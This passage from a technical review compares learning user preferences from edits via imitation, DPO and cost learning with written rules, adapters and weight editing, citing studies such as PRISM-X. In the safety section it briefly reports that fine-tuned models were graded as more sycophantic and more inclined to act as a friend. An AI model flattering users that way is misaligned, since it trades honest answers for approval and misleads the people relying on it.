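where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Before training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the bracket is 0 and the term is $\log\sigma(0)=-0.69$. Suppose training makes the bullets about seven times ($e^2$) as likely as before and the sentence seven times less likely. With $\beta=0.5$ the bracket becomes 2, and the term rises to $-0.13$, close to its maximum of 0.

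Cost learning ignores the wording of the user's version and keeps only its distance from the draft, here 5 tokens. The developers first fit a function $f$ that predicts the cost of a draft,

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\big)^2,$$

and then use reinforcement learning to train a model whose responses have a low predicted cost:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RL}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\bar f(x_i,y)+\beta\,g_\pi(x_i,y)\big].$$

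The second term, which uses the same $g_\pi$ as DPO, penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The function $\bar f$ is a pessimistic version of $\hat f$ that gives each response the highest cost predicted by any function consistent with the log. It is pessimistic because the log contains only the reference model's drafts, so $\hat f$ may wrongly predict a low cost for responses unlike them.

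The three objectives treat an unedited draft differently, which Misra and colleagues don't discuss. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the draft again, and cost learning records a cost of zero. In DPO the two texts are identical, so the bracket is 0 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from the record. The British adults in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77% of the model's paragraphs unedited, so DPO would make no use of that share of their log.

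A different weakness of imitation is that it can also make the unedited text more likely. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), supervised fine-tuning on human-corrected translations raised the likelihood of the original machine translations, even though the model never saw them in training. The two versions share most of their words, so learning one partly teaches the other. Preference training did widen the gap in likelihood between them.

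### From edits to preferences

The usual justification for DPO assumes that people compare two responses a model wrote independently. In a log of edits, the second text is an edited version of the first, so that justification doesn't apply, and Misra and colleagues give a different one.

They start by defining an ideal model. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average edit cost when the user receives $y$ in context $x$. The ideal model keeps that cost low without moving too far from the reference model:

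$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $\beta$ works like a temperature. If it is small, the ideal model writes almost only the responses that need the least editing, and if it is large, the ideal model stays close to the reference model.

Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$. The main assumption, which the researchers call the balance equation, is

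$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}.$$

If the ideal model would write the bullets three times as often as the sentence, the user turns the sentence into bullets three times as often as she does the reverse.

Now consider a pair in the log that contains both texts. Either the model drafted $y$ and the user turned it into $y'$, or the model drafted $y'$ and she turned it into $y$. In each case the log counts her version as the preferred one. The odds that this is $y'$ are therefore

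$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}=e^{(c(x,y)-c(x,y'))/\beta}.$$

The first step uses the balance equation. The second inserts the formula for the ideal model, and the reference probabilities cancel. The log-odds are the difference in cost divided by $\beta$, so

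$$P(y'\succ y\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the sentence has a cost of 0.8, the bullets have a cost of 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The log-odds are $0.5/0.5=1$, so the odds are 2.72 to 1, and the probability that a logged edit between the two goes from the sentence to the bullets is about 73%. To see why the reference model drops out, suppose it writes the sentence 20% of the time and the bullets 10% of the time. The ideal model's odds for the bullets are then only $0.5\times2.72=1.36$ to 1, so the user is 1.36 times as likely to edit a sentence draft into bullets as to edit a bullet draft into the sentence. But the sentence is drafted twice as often, which brings the odds in the log back to 2.72 to 1. With the same costs, the probability would be 99% if $\beta$ were 0.1 and 52% if it were 5.

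This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard account of how people choose between two options, and DPO assumes it. The paper's main text states the result without $\beta$, which would give 62% in the example, but the appendix includes $\beta$. The appendix proves the guarantee for a variant of DPO without the multiplier $\beta$, while the experiments use standard DPO.

The balance equation holds only for users who sometimes make a text worse. A user who turns paragraphs into bullets and never does the opposite violates it, because the right-hand side would have to be infinite, and the ideal model gives some probability to every response that the reference model can write. The equation may still be a useful approximation, since models of choice usually allow for some inconsistency, but real editing is mostly one-way.

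### How editing shrinks the distance to the ideal

A second assumption concerns how thoroughly the user edits. Whatever draft she gets, she turns it into the single best response with a probability of at least $\gamma$. Together the two assumptions imply what Misra and colleagues call a contraction property:

$$\big\|q\circ\pi-\pi_\star\big\|_{\text{TV}}\le(1-\gamma)\,\big\|\pi-\pi_\star\big\|_{\text{TV}}.$$

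The expression $q\circ\pi$ stands for the texts the user produces by editing model $\pi$'s output. The distance is total variation, which is 0 if two sources produce the same texts equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The proof first shows that editing doesn't change the ideal model's overall mix of outputs. Under the balance equation, the user moves as many of the ideal model's drafts from $y$ to $y'$ as from $y'$ to $y$, so individual texts change but the mix stays the same. It then compares an ordinary model's drafts with the ideal model's. In a share $\gamma$ of cases, the user ends up with the best response whichever model wrote the draft, so a difference between the two models can survive editing only in the remaining share, $1-\gamma$.

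If the model starts 0.9 away from the ideal and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the edited texts are at most 0.18 away. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, they may still be 0.81 away. A model that imitates the edits perfectly ends up as far from the ideal as the edits are.

The model could then write new drafts for the user to edit, and the developers could train it on the edits. A second round would bring the distances down to 0.036 and 0.73. The researchers prove that repeating this procedure shrinks the average excess cost per request towards zero, but they didn't run it. Each round needs more edits than the one before because sampling error has to shrink as fast as the distance does. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, every round needs at least four times as many edits as the previous one.

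For text, the assumption about $\gamma$ is hard to take literally. Hardly anyone editing a 100-word summary will arrive at one particular wording out of all possible ones, so $\gamma$ would be practically zero and the guarantee would disappear. In the paper's own example of a user who satisfies both assumptions, her edits don't depend on the draft. With five possible responses and $\gamma$ at 0.5, she ends up with the best one 60% of the time and with each of the other four 10% of the time, even when the draft was already the best. The lemma is best read as a precise version of a plausible idea, that imitation works better the more thorough the user's edits are.

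### Which signal needs the least data

For each method, Misra and colleagues prove a bound on how many edits are enough to come within a chosen error of the ideal model.

Imitation has two sources of error. The first is the limited number of logged edits. This error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many edits. The second is the gap that remains between the user's edited responses and what she wants, which more data can't remove. Imitation therefore needs the least data when the user edits thoroughly or the reference model is already close to what she wants.

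Preference training has no such floor. The user's version only has to be better than the draft, so partial edits are useful too. Preference training does need coverage, meaning that the logged pairs have to resemble the responses the trained model will write, or what it learns about them may be wrong. In the full version of the theorem, the number of edits needed grows with the square of a coefficient that measures this mismatch. If the mismatch is small, preference training can need far less data than the other two methods.

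Cost learning works best when edit cost depends on the draft in a simple way and the reference model already writes near-ideal responses reasonably often. If the user wants bullets and the reference model uses them in one draft out of 100, the relevant term in the bound is 100 times as large as for a model that always uses them. Of the three methods, only cost learning has a guarantee that doesn't rely on the balance equation.

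Developers can't use the bounds to decide how many edits to collect. In the bound for preference training, allowing a response to become up to 20 times as likely as before multiplies the required data by more than 160,000 through one factor alone. A 20-fold increase is small for a 100-word text, about 3% per word. So the theorems compare the methods by what makes each one hard.

All three results also assume that the model can represent the ideal and that future requests resemble the logged ones. The ideal is the model that minimizes the user's editing plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a user leaves mediocre drafts mostly unedited, those drafts count as close to ideal. Gröner and Chiou's study suggests that this happens, since participants' ratings of drafts were only weakly related to how much they edited them.

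### Thorough and partial editors

In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the drafts and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. The log contained 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The texts came from four sources, including books, legislative bills and research papers. As in PRELUDE, the user's latent preference depended on the source, which the assistant wasn't given.

Misra and colleagues made each log twice, once with each of two kinds of simulated editor. The thorough editor (their "strong user") corrects a draft for every item in the preference. The partial editor (their "weak user") corrects it for only some items, picked at random each time, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Both want the same final text, so in the theory they share an ideal and differ only in $\gamma$.

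The thorough editor then tested every model on 200 requests, regardless of which editor had supplied its training data. The score is the word-level edit distance divided by the length of the draft, averaged over three runs. A score of 0.95 means about 95 word changes per 100 words of draft, and the score can exceed 1 when the user adds a lot of text.

| | Summaries, log from thorough editor | Summaries, log from partial editor | Emails, log from thorough editor | Emails, log from partial editor |
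|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation's results fit the theorem. On summaries, it cut editing by 43% with the thorough editor's log and by almost nothing with the partial editor's, though the second figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

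The email results also fit the theory for preference training, because DPO did equally well with either log. The summary results don't, because DPO trained on thorough edits did worse than both DPO trained on partial edits and no training at all. One likely cause is that the models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. For all the methods, the researchers cut off any output that began to repeat, but the text before the cut was probably bad too. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of training failure.

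*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) provides some independent support for learning preferences from small edits. In it, training on pairs of adjacent versions from a chain of targeted revisions worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses or on complete rewrites.

### Combining the methods

The fourth row of the table comes from a model trained on both objectives at once, by maximizing $\ell_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}$. The two terms are the averages from the formulas above, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. On summaries this was by far the best method, cutting the editing by 78% with the thorough editor's log and by 62% with the partial editor's. On emails with the partial editor's log, it was no better than no training.

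Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose $\lambda$ badly. They picked the training settings under which the model gave the highest likelihood to 200 held-out edits, but a model that predicts edits well may not need the least editing. Evidence from translation supports their suspicion. *StalePO* (2026) reports on 24,220 English segments whose Hindi machine translations people had corrected. The corrected versions were closer to the old translation system's output (0.43 edits per word away on average) than to that of a newer, larger model (0.52). When translations were scored against these corrections, better ones got worse scores because they had less in common with the old drafts. Choosing a model by how well it predicts the edits of someone who only partly corrects drafts risks the same mistake.

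The last row of the table is a different kind of combination. The developers keep all three trained models, and an algorithm decides during use which one answers each request. It tries each model once. In round $t$ it then picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

where $N(\pi)$ is how often it has used model $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of that model's drafts. The first part is the average cost so far. The second is a bonus for models that the algorithm has rarely tried, whose averages are unreliable.

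The researchers set $\alpha$ to 150, roughly the average cost of editing a draft from the untrained model. Suppose the algorithm has used one model 40 times at an average cost of 30 words, and another 5 times at an average of 120. In round 46 the values are $30-46=-16$ and $120-131=-11$, so it picks the first model again. But the second model's bonus keeps growing, and within ten rounds the algorithm tries it again. The user has to correct the bad drafts that come from such trials.

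Choosing among models didn't win in any of the four settings. Its supposed advantage is that it never does very badly. The researchers measured this by each method's largest gap to the best score in any setting, and reported 0.159 for choosing among models and 0.161 for the joint objective. With standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.01, the two are tied. The averages in the table favor the choosing method more, with a largest gap of 0.08 against 0.15, perhaps because the published figures take the worst gap in each run before averaging. For emails with the thorough editor's log, the choosing method did slightly worse than all three models it chose from. A mixture can do that only by chance, so results from 200 rounds and three runs are noisy.

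The researchers also tested the same trained models with a different editor, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same latent preferences. The joint objective again did best on summaries, at 0.18 with the thorough editor's log. The choosing method again had the smallest worst-case gap, though its lead was within the noise. This tests whether the results depend on one model's way of editing, but not what happens when the user's preferences change.

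Even the best model for summaries sometimes applied the wrong preference to a text. The researchers show two successes, in which the model used questions and answers for one text and bullet points for another, as the user wanted. They also show two failures, a summary about drug development in questions and answers when the user wanted an inquisitive text with emojis and foreshadowing, and a plain paragraph about two ministers when the user wanted questions and answers. CIPHER's store mixed up formats in a similar way, so putting the preference in the weights doesn't remove the problem of deciding where it applies.

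### What the experiment leaves open

The theorems concern how much data each method needs, but the experiment used only one log size per task, so it can't show how quickly the methods improve with more data or whether a few hundred edits would be enough. Someone who edits 20 summaries a day would need almost three years to produce 20,000 edits. A company could collect that many within days from all its customers combined, but not from a single customer.

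The researchers analyzed cost learning, which uses the signal that is easiest to collect, a single number per draft. They didn't test it because it was hard to implement, and they describe computing the pessimistic cost as impractical in general.

The partial editor is also more helpful than many people would be, because it picks its items at random and so every preference eventually appears in the log. A person who never corrects the tone leaves no evidence about tone, however many drafts she edits. Results from real feedback other than edits are mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on people's replies to chatbots in two large collections of conversations. Using the content of that feedback, and not just whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

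For choosing between written rules and fine-tuning, the main gap in the tables is that they include no system that writes rules, no in-context examples and no oracle. The scores are also not directly comparable with CIPHER's, although both come from summaries and emails with hidden preferences. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout, different documents, and a running total of edited tokens that included edits to CIPHER's first drafts, written before it had learned any preferences. The fine-tuned models started from a smaller model, had a different editor, and were scored relative to the length of the draft. Their scores also left out the thousands of logged edits used to train them.

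## Comparisons of written rules with personal fine-tuning

Several research groups have compared text in the prompt with learned weights. The systems in the experiments below learned about the user from ratings, past writing or a stated preference, not from edits. In the most direct test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people judged models that had been adapted to them.

### Four models and 530 returning participants

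In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries took part in a study called PRISM. They described themselves, wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should behave, and rated responses from a pool of 21 models, giving about 46 ratings each on average. In September 2025, 530 of them returned for a paid experiment that took 52 minutes on average. These 530 came from 52 countries, with 42% from the UK or the US.

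Each participant talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which.

| Model | What it learned or received |
|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing beyond Meta's own training of Llama 3.1 8B |
| Pooled fine-tuning | DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants together |
| Personal fine-tuning | DPO on the same ratings, with learned vectors for each user |
| Prompting | No new training, but a text about the user in the prompt |

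The researchers randomly gave the prompted model one of two texts. One listed demographic details such as age, gender and employment. The other added a summary of the user's preferences, which is the closest thing in this experiment to the preference descriptions of CIPHER or PROSE. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the user's demographic details, own description of good AI behavior, past conversations and ratings. The researchers also varied whether the prompted model was the 8B or 70B version of Llama.

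The personal model doesn't have a separate set of weights for each person. It puts ten vectors in front of the user's message, in the place where words would normally go, although the vectors don't correspond to any words. For user $u$ they are a weighted mix of components that all users share:

$$e_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}V_k.$$

Only the mixing weights $w_{u,k}$ belong to one person. If $\ell(e)$ is the DPO objective from the previous section with the vectors $e$ in front of the prompt, training maximizes

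$$\alpha\,\ell(e_u)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0),$$

where $e_0$ stands for a generic user. The second term teaches the model a default for people it knows nothing about.

Participants discussed a topic of their choice, something connected to their values, a controversial issue and their emotional well-being. For each subject, they picked their favorite of the four first replies, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, then ranked the conversations and rated them from 0 to 100.

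| Model | Favorite first reply | Odds of being the favorite, relative to generic (95% interval) | Rating, relative to generic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) |

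Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, while prompting did worse than no personalization. Most of the gain came from pooled training, which learned what people in general like. The personal vectors added only 1.46 points (p = .035 after correction for multiple tests), about a quarter of the total gain. Their advantage over pooled training was borderline in the choice of first replies (p = .054 after correction) and not significant in the final rankings (p = .31).

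Reply length explains some of the remaining difference. First replies averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, prompting's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, but personal fine-tuning still had a significant advantage over the generic model on every measure.

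### What the written summary contributed

The pooled figure for prompting combines two texts with very different results. Models that received only demographic details got an average rating of 52, and models that also received the written summary got 59, with standard errors below 1. The personal model got 65, which was 5.78 points above the generic model, so the generic model also scored about 59. Compared with the generic model, then, prompting with the summary seems to have made no difference, while demographic details alone seem to have lowered ratings. This comparison uses averages from different groups of participants. Kirk and colleagues do not report a test of it, and they describe the differences between the prompting conditions as minimal. It matters for written rules because a system that learns from edits has no reason to include someone's age and employment status in the prompt.

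A summary that changes nothing is still a poor result for this approach. The information was two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their description from 2023 still represented their preferences, so its age probably wasn't the reason. Kirk and colleagues point out that they used small open models and didn't optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

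The comparison was also uneven because the fine-tuned models had learned from tens of thousands of ratings by other people, while the prompted model was the generic one with a paragraph added to its prompt. No participant talked to the pooled model with a written summary in its prompt, which would have shown whether ten learned vectors capture more about a person than a paragraph does.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

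Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, description of good AI behavior and statement of values. In one version it held its own conversations with the four models, and in the other it read and ranked the person's real conversations.

Both versions of the simulated users gave nearly the same overall scores as people did (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99), but the version that read real conversations ranked pooled fine-tuning above personal fine-tuning. Simulated users could detect the large differences between methods, but they were unreliable on the small difference between pooled and personal fine-tuning, which determines whether adapting to the individual is worthwhile.

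The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked the same favorite as the real participant in 40.1% of cases when it read that person's conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time, which is a fairer ceiling than 100%. The simulated users also preferred whichever model came first in their prompt. When they held their own conversations, they ranked that model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

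Simulated users also talked differently from people. On a ten-point scale for flattery and excessive agreement, simulated users averaged 3.41 and people 1.18. Simulated users favored general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Gröner and Chiou had found that simulated users edit differently from people.

This part of the study also tests how much a written description can capture about a person's preferences. GPT-4o had only text about each participant, including the participant's own words, and predicted their favorites slightly better than chance. Kirk and colleagues consider their simulation fairly naive, so a better model or a fuller description might predict more accurately.

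### Adapters trained on a person's own writing

A more common way to fine-tune for one person is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. The usual kind is LoRA. Researchers often test adapters on LaMP and its extension LongLaMP, benchmarks that contain people's past texts. The system writes something the user has also written, such as a headline for the same article, and is scored on how much the two texts overlap. ROUGE-L measures this overlap by the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

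Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, used the 100 people with the longest histories and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| System | Abstracts | Reviews | Posts on a topic | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.324 |
| Retrieved past texts in the prompt | 0.205 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.347 |
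| Written profile in the prompt | 0.186 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| Fine-tuned on other users | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.456 |
| The same, plus a personal adapter | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.182 | 0.454 |
| The researchers' full method | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.461 |

The full method trains the personal adapter further with DPO and then changes how the model picks each word. It compares the personal model with the one fine-tuned on other users, and picks the word $w$ with the highest value of

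$$r(w)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{user}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{shared}}(w)^{\alpha}},$$

considering only words that the personal model finds at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the personal model would begin a summary with "The" 40% of the time and with a bullet 30% of the time, while the shared model gives these 60% and 2%. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, "The" scores −0.76 and the bullet −0.03, so the assistant writes the bullet. The method exaggerates whatever distinguishes this user from everyone else.

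The written profile barely helped on any task and made paper titles worse. Retrieved texts did better than the profile on all five tasks. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) also describes retrieved past items as the strongest approach that needs no training, because they keep details that a description loses. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found the same when users supplied finished texts.

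The adapters' lead overstates the advantage of personal fine-tuning over written rules. For headlines, fine-tuning on other users' data raised the score from 0.105 to 0.179, and the personal adapter added only 0.003. For paper titles, the personal adapter added nothing. The shared training had mostly taught the models what a headline or a title looks like. Personal adapters contributed more on abstracts and reviews, where people have more room for their own style. As in PRISM-X, the researchers gave the profile only to the model without shared training. Word overlap also underrates written rules, because a text can follow a rule perfectly and share few words with what the user wrote.

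*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on LaMP with Qwen3-8B, a somewhat newer model. The written profile beat the personal adapter on headlines (0.146 against 0.128), paper titles (0.352 against 0.342) and paraphrased tweets (0.435 against 0.422). The adapter was better at predicting the star ratings a user would give. The adapter's scores for paper titles are suspicious because two of the three match the unadapted model's scores to three decimal places. Either the adapter changed almost nothing or someone copied the wrong numbers.

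### Checking that the gain is personal

Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProTTT*, ran several methods both with and without information about the user. One method generates an adapter directly from a written profile. At predicting which arguments would persuade a user, it scored 0.570 with the user's information and 0.571 without it, where 0.5 is chance. The unadapted model scored 0.466, so without this control the method's lead would have looked like successful personalization.

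The same experiments compared a written profile, a separately trained adapter and the user's records, using a small base model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| System | Persuasion (higher is better) | Error in predicted ratings (lower is better) | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.466 | 2.10 | 27% |
| Written profile | 0.411 | 2.98 | 31% |
| Retrieved records | 0.436 | 1.76 | 49% |
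| Full history in the prompt | 0.475 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Personal adapter | 0.524 | 1.80 | 24% |
| ProTTT | 0.624 | 0.77 | 33% |

The adapter did better than the profile on two tasks and worse on the third, where retrieved records worked far better than either. A model this small may also be unable to make much use of a profile. In PRISM-X, the written summary at least did no harm with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

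ProTTT, the paper's proposed method, starts every user with the same adapter and updates it on that person's history. The shared adapter is first trained on other users so that, after these updates, the model can write an accurate profile of the person. Without the user's history, the scores for persuasion and ratings were 0.518 and 1.35, so a good part of the gain came from knowing the individual.

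### Preferences edited into the weights

In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights one preference at a time. They used model editing, a family of techniques for replacing a single association in a model without retraining it on a large dataset. They expressed each preference as a subject and a target, such as "restaurants" and "peanut-free", and adjusted the weights until questions about the subject led to the target.

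In the comparison with prompting, up to ten turns of unrelated conversation came before a question to which the preference was relevant. The prompted model was given the preference at the start of the conversation, while the edited model had only its changed weights. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer showed any awareness of the preference. By the eighth turn, fewer than 20% of answers from the prompted model showed awareness, while the rate for the edited models stayed high throughout.

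This is a fair test of what happens when a user mentions an allergy once and then talks about other things. It doesn't test stored rules, because a system like CIPHER adds the relevant rule to the prompt with every request. Huang and colleagues left out a system that retrieves preferences, arguing that their dataset was too small for one and that earlier work found retrieval has the same problem in long conversations. They concede that prompting may be good enough for short conversations. No people took part, and the preferences came from synthetic profiles.

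Editing a preference into a model's weights also raises a problem of scope. ROME, a well-known editing technique, reliably taught the model to answer direct questions such as "What's my hobby?" but did poorly on rewordings and on indirect questions such as "What should I do this weekend?" Adding synonyms for the subject and the target to the edit improved performance, and three synonyms brought most of the benefit. Someone still has to decide which questions a preference covers, just as someone has to decide whether the written rule "use bullet points" applies to film reviews.

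### The amount of data per user

A common expectation is that rules win when there is little data about a user and fine-tuning wins when there is a lot.

| What the system had about each user | What did better |
|---|---|
| One stated preference | Edited weights, if the prompt mentioned the preference once and unrelated turns followed |
| About 46 ratings and a self-description | Fine-tuning, mostly thanks to other people's ratings |
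| A long history (about 18,000 tokens in the persuasion task) | Adapter or prompt, depending on the task |
| The 100 longest histories in a benchmark | Personal adapters, which beat a profile on all five tasks and retrieved texts on four |

The results don't follow the expected pattern, since learned weights also won in the first two rows. The reason in PRISM-X is that the training borrowed from other people. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, take this idea further. In their method all users share the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$, and a short vector $z_u$ holds everything specific to one person:

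$$\Delta W_u = B\,\operatorname{diag}(z_u)\,A.$$

A second network estimates $z_u$ from a few examples, without further training for that user. They report good results from a single example, but warn that an adapter trained separately on so little data tends to overfit, learning incidental details of the examples instead of the preference.

They also found that an ordinary model improved substantially, without further training, when it was given a description of the user's preferences that people had worked out from past interactions. The machine-written profiles in the other experiments mostly failed to do this. The quality of the description may therefore matter more than whether the preferences are stored as text or in the model's weights, although the models and tasks also differed.

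None of these experiments compares written rules with personal fine-tuning on increasing amounts of the same people's edits. The data sizes also come from different tasks and models, so the table can't show at what size one approach starts to outperform the other.

### Cost, safety and portability

The most common argument for written rules is that they don't require training a model for each user. Park and colleagues took 11.7 seconds to train one adapter for their 0.6-billion-parameter model on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a million users would take about 136 days on one such processor, and larger models need more time. ProTTT cut the time to 2.8 seconds and can update an adapter with new data without starting again. Huang and colleagues' edits took between 0.2 and 13.6 seconds each, depending on the technique.

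Training an adapter for each user is no longer always necessary. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* describes methods from 2026 that produce an adapter directly from a user's profile and history. But a model has to write the profile first, so these methods need some of the same computation as written rules. Park and colleagues left the time for writing profiles out of their measurements because an outside service did it. The argument that written rules use fewer resources therefore holds for large models and separate adapters, but it has weakened, and none of these experiments measured the total resources that both approaches use for the same users.

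The safety argument for written rules is that they leave the weights unchanged, so a company's tests of its model remain valid. PRISM-X supports the concern about fine-tuning. A model that graded the conversations scored the fine-tuned models as more sycophantic than the others (by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale) and more inclined to act as a friend (by 0.63). Participants gave higher ratings when models showed either trait. Pooled fine-tuning uses the same ratings, so the change isn't specific to personal training, but a company would have to test for it either way.

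Smaller changes to the weights may do less damage. Huang and colleagues found that scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about 1.3 percentage points after their edits, but they didn't test whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Researchers mostly assert that prompts are safe. However, a rule such as "never contradict me" can make an unchanged model sycophantic, and the company that built the model won't have tested it with that rule. None of these experiments ran the same safety tests on both a model with written rules and a model with personal weights.

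There is better evidence that rules can move to a new model. POPI's descriptions usually helped models that had played no part in its training, and the coding rules that Giampieri's tool learned with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 a small further gain. Adapters only fit the model they were trained with. When Park and colleagues switched to a Llama model, they had to learn a new starting point, and then the method worked again. A provider that keeps its users' histories can likewise retrain their adapters for a new model. Portability matters more when the provider has deleted the histories or a user wants to take her preferences to another company.

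### Unspoken habits, prompt space and consistency

Advocates of fine-tuning argue that weights can capture habits that are hard to put into words. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is why the personal vectors kept their advantage after the team controlled for length. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because a description can also fail for other reasons, for example if it summarizes the preferences poorly or the model ignores it. To show that a preference is hard to put into words, researchers would have to give the model the best description anyone can write and find that trained weights still do better.

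ProTTT's results point somewhat the other way. Its training rewards an adapter for encoding the contents of a written profile. With this training, updating an adapter on the user's history gave 0.624 on persuasion and an error of 0.77 on ratings, compared with 0.501 and 2.48 without it. Much of the useful information in these tasks could evidently be put into words, though the model used it better as weights. Predicting ratings involves less personal style than writing does, so we can infer little from this about someone's prose.

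It is well established that storing preferences in weights saves prompt space. In PRISM-X, the personal vectors took up the space of 10 tokens, the demographic details took 175, and the summary with those details took 581. Storing preferences in weights also saves time compared with putting a long history in the prompt, but its advantage over a few written rules is doubtful. In Park and colleagues' measurements, a full history in the prompt took 273.5 milliseconds per request, an adapter took 29.6, and a written profile took 15.9, almost the same as no personalization (15.3). The adapter was slower than the profile because running it takes longer than reading a short text.

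The evidence is mixed on whether models apply a preference more consistently when it is trained into their weights than when it is written in the prompt. Huang and colleagues' edited models were more consistent in long conversations, under the conditions described above. In PRISM-X, which put the text about the user in the system prompt, the odds of preferring the prompted model were about 0.8 both after the first reply and after the whole conversation, so its effect showed no sign of fading over a few turns. Misra and colleagues' fine-tuned models sometimes used the wrong format for a text, so training doesn't guarantee consistency.

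Song and colleagues tested how steady each method stayed when they added an explicit instruction, such as to write in a warm, humorous style. On paper titles, the instruction cut the overlap with the user's own title from 0.387 to 0.202 for retrieved texts and from 0.352 to 0.295 for the written profile. Two methods that represent the user as learned vectors stayed at about 0.40. They may have kept their scores partly by overriding the instruction, since a warm, humorous title shouldn't look much like the sober one the user wrote. However, judges found that Song and colleagues' method followed the style instructions best when paraphrasing tweets, which counts against that explanation. The test didn't include separately trained personal adapters.

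## Whether readable rules give users insight and control

A readable rule gives a user insight and control only if four conditions hold. The rule has to describe her preferences accurately, and the assistant has to follow it. She has to read the rule and correct it if it's wrong, and her correction has to change what the assistant does afterward. Most studies test only one or two of these conditions.

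### Whether the rule is true of the user

CIPHER's descriptions matched the right kind of document only about half the time, but people and models can do much better when they can see the evidence. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RealPref, a benchmark with 100 synthetic users who reveal their preferences while chatting with an assistant. One user, for example, finds gym workouts monotonous and would rather dance at community events. Human testers read 200 conversations in which the user never stated the preference outright, and picked the option that suited the user from a list of four in 96% to 98% of cases. However, a model had written each conversation to reveal a preference already stated in a sentence, and a real edit may not come from a preference that anyone has put into words.

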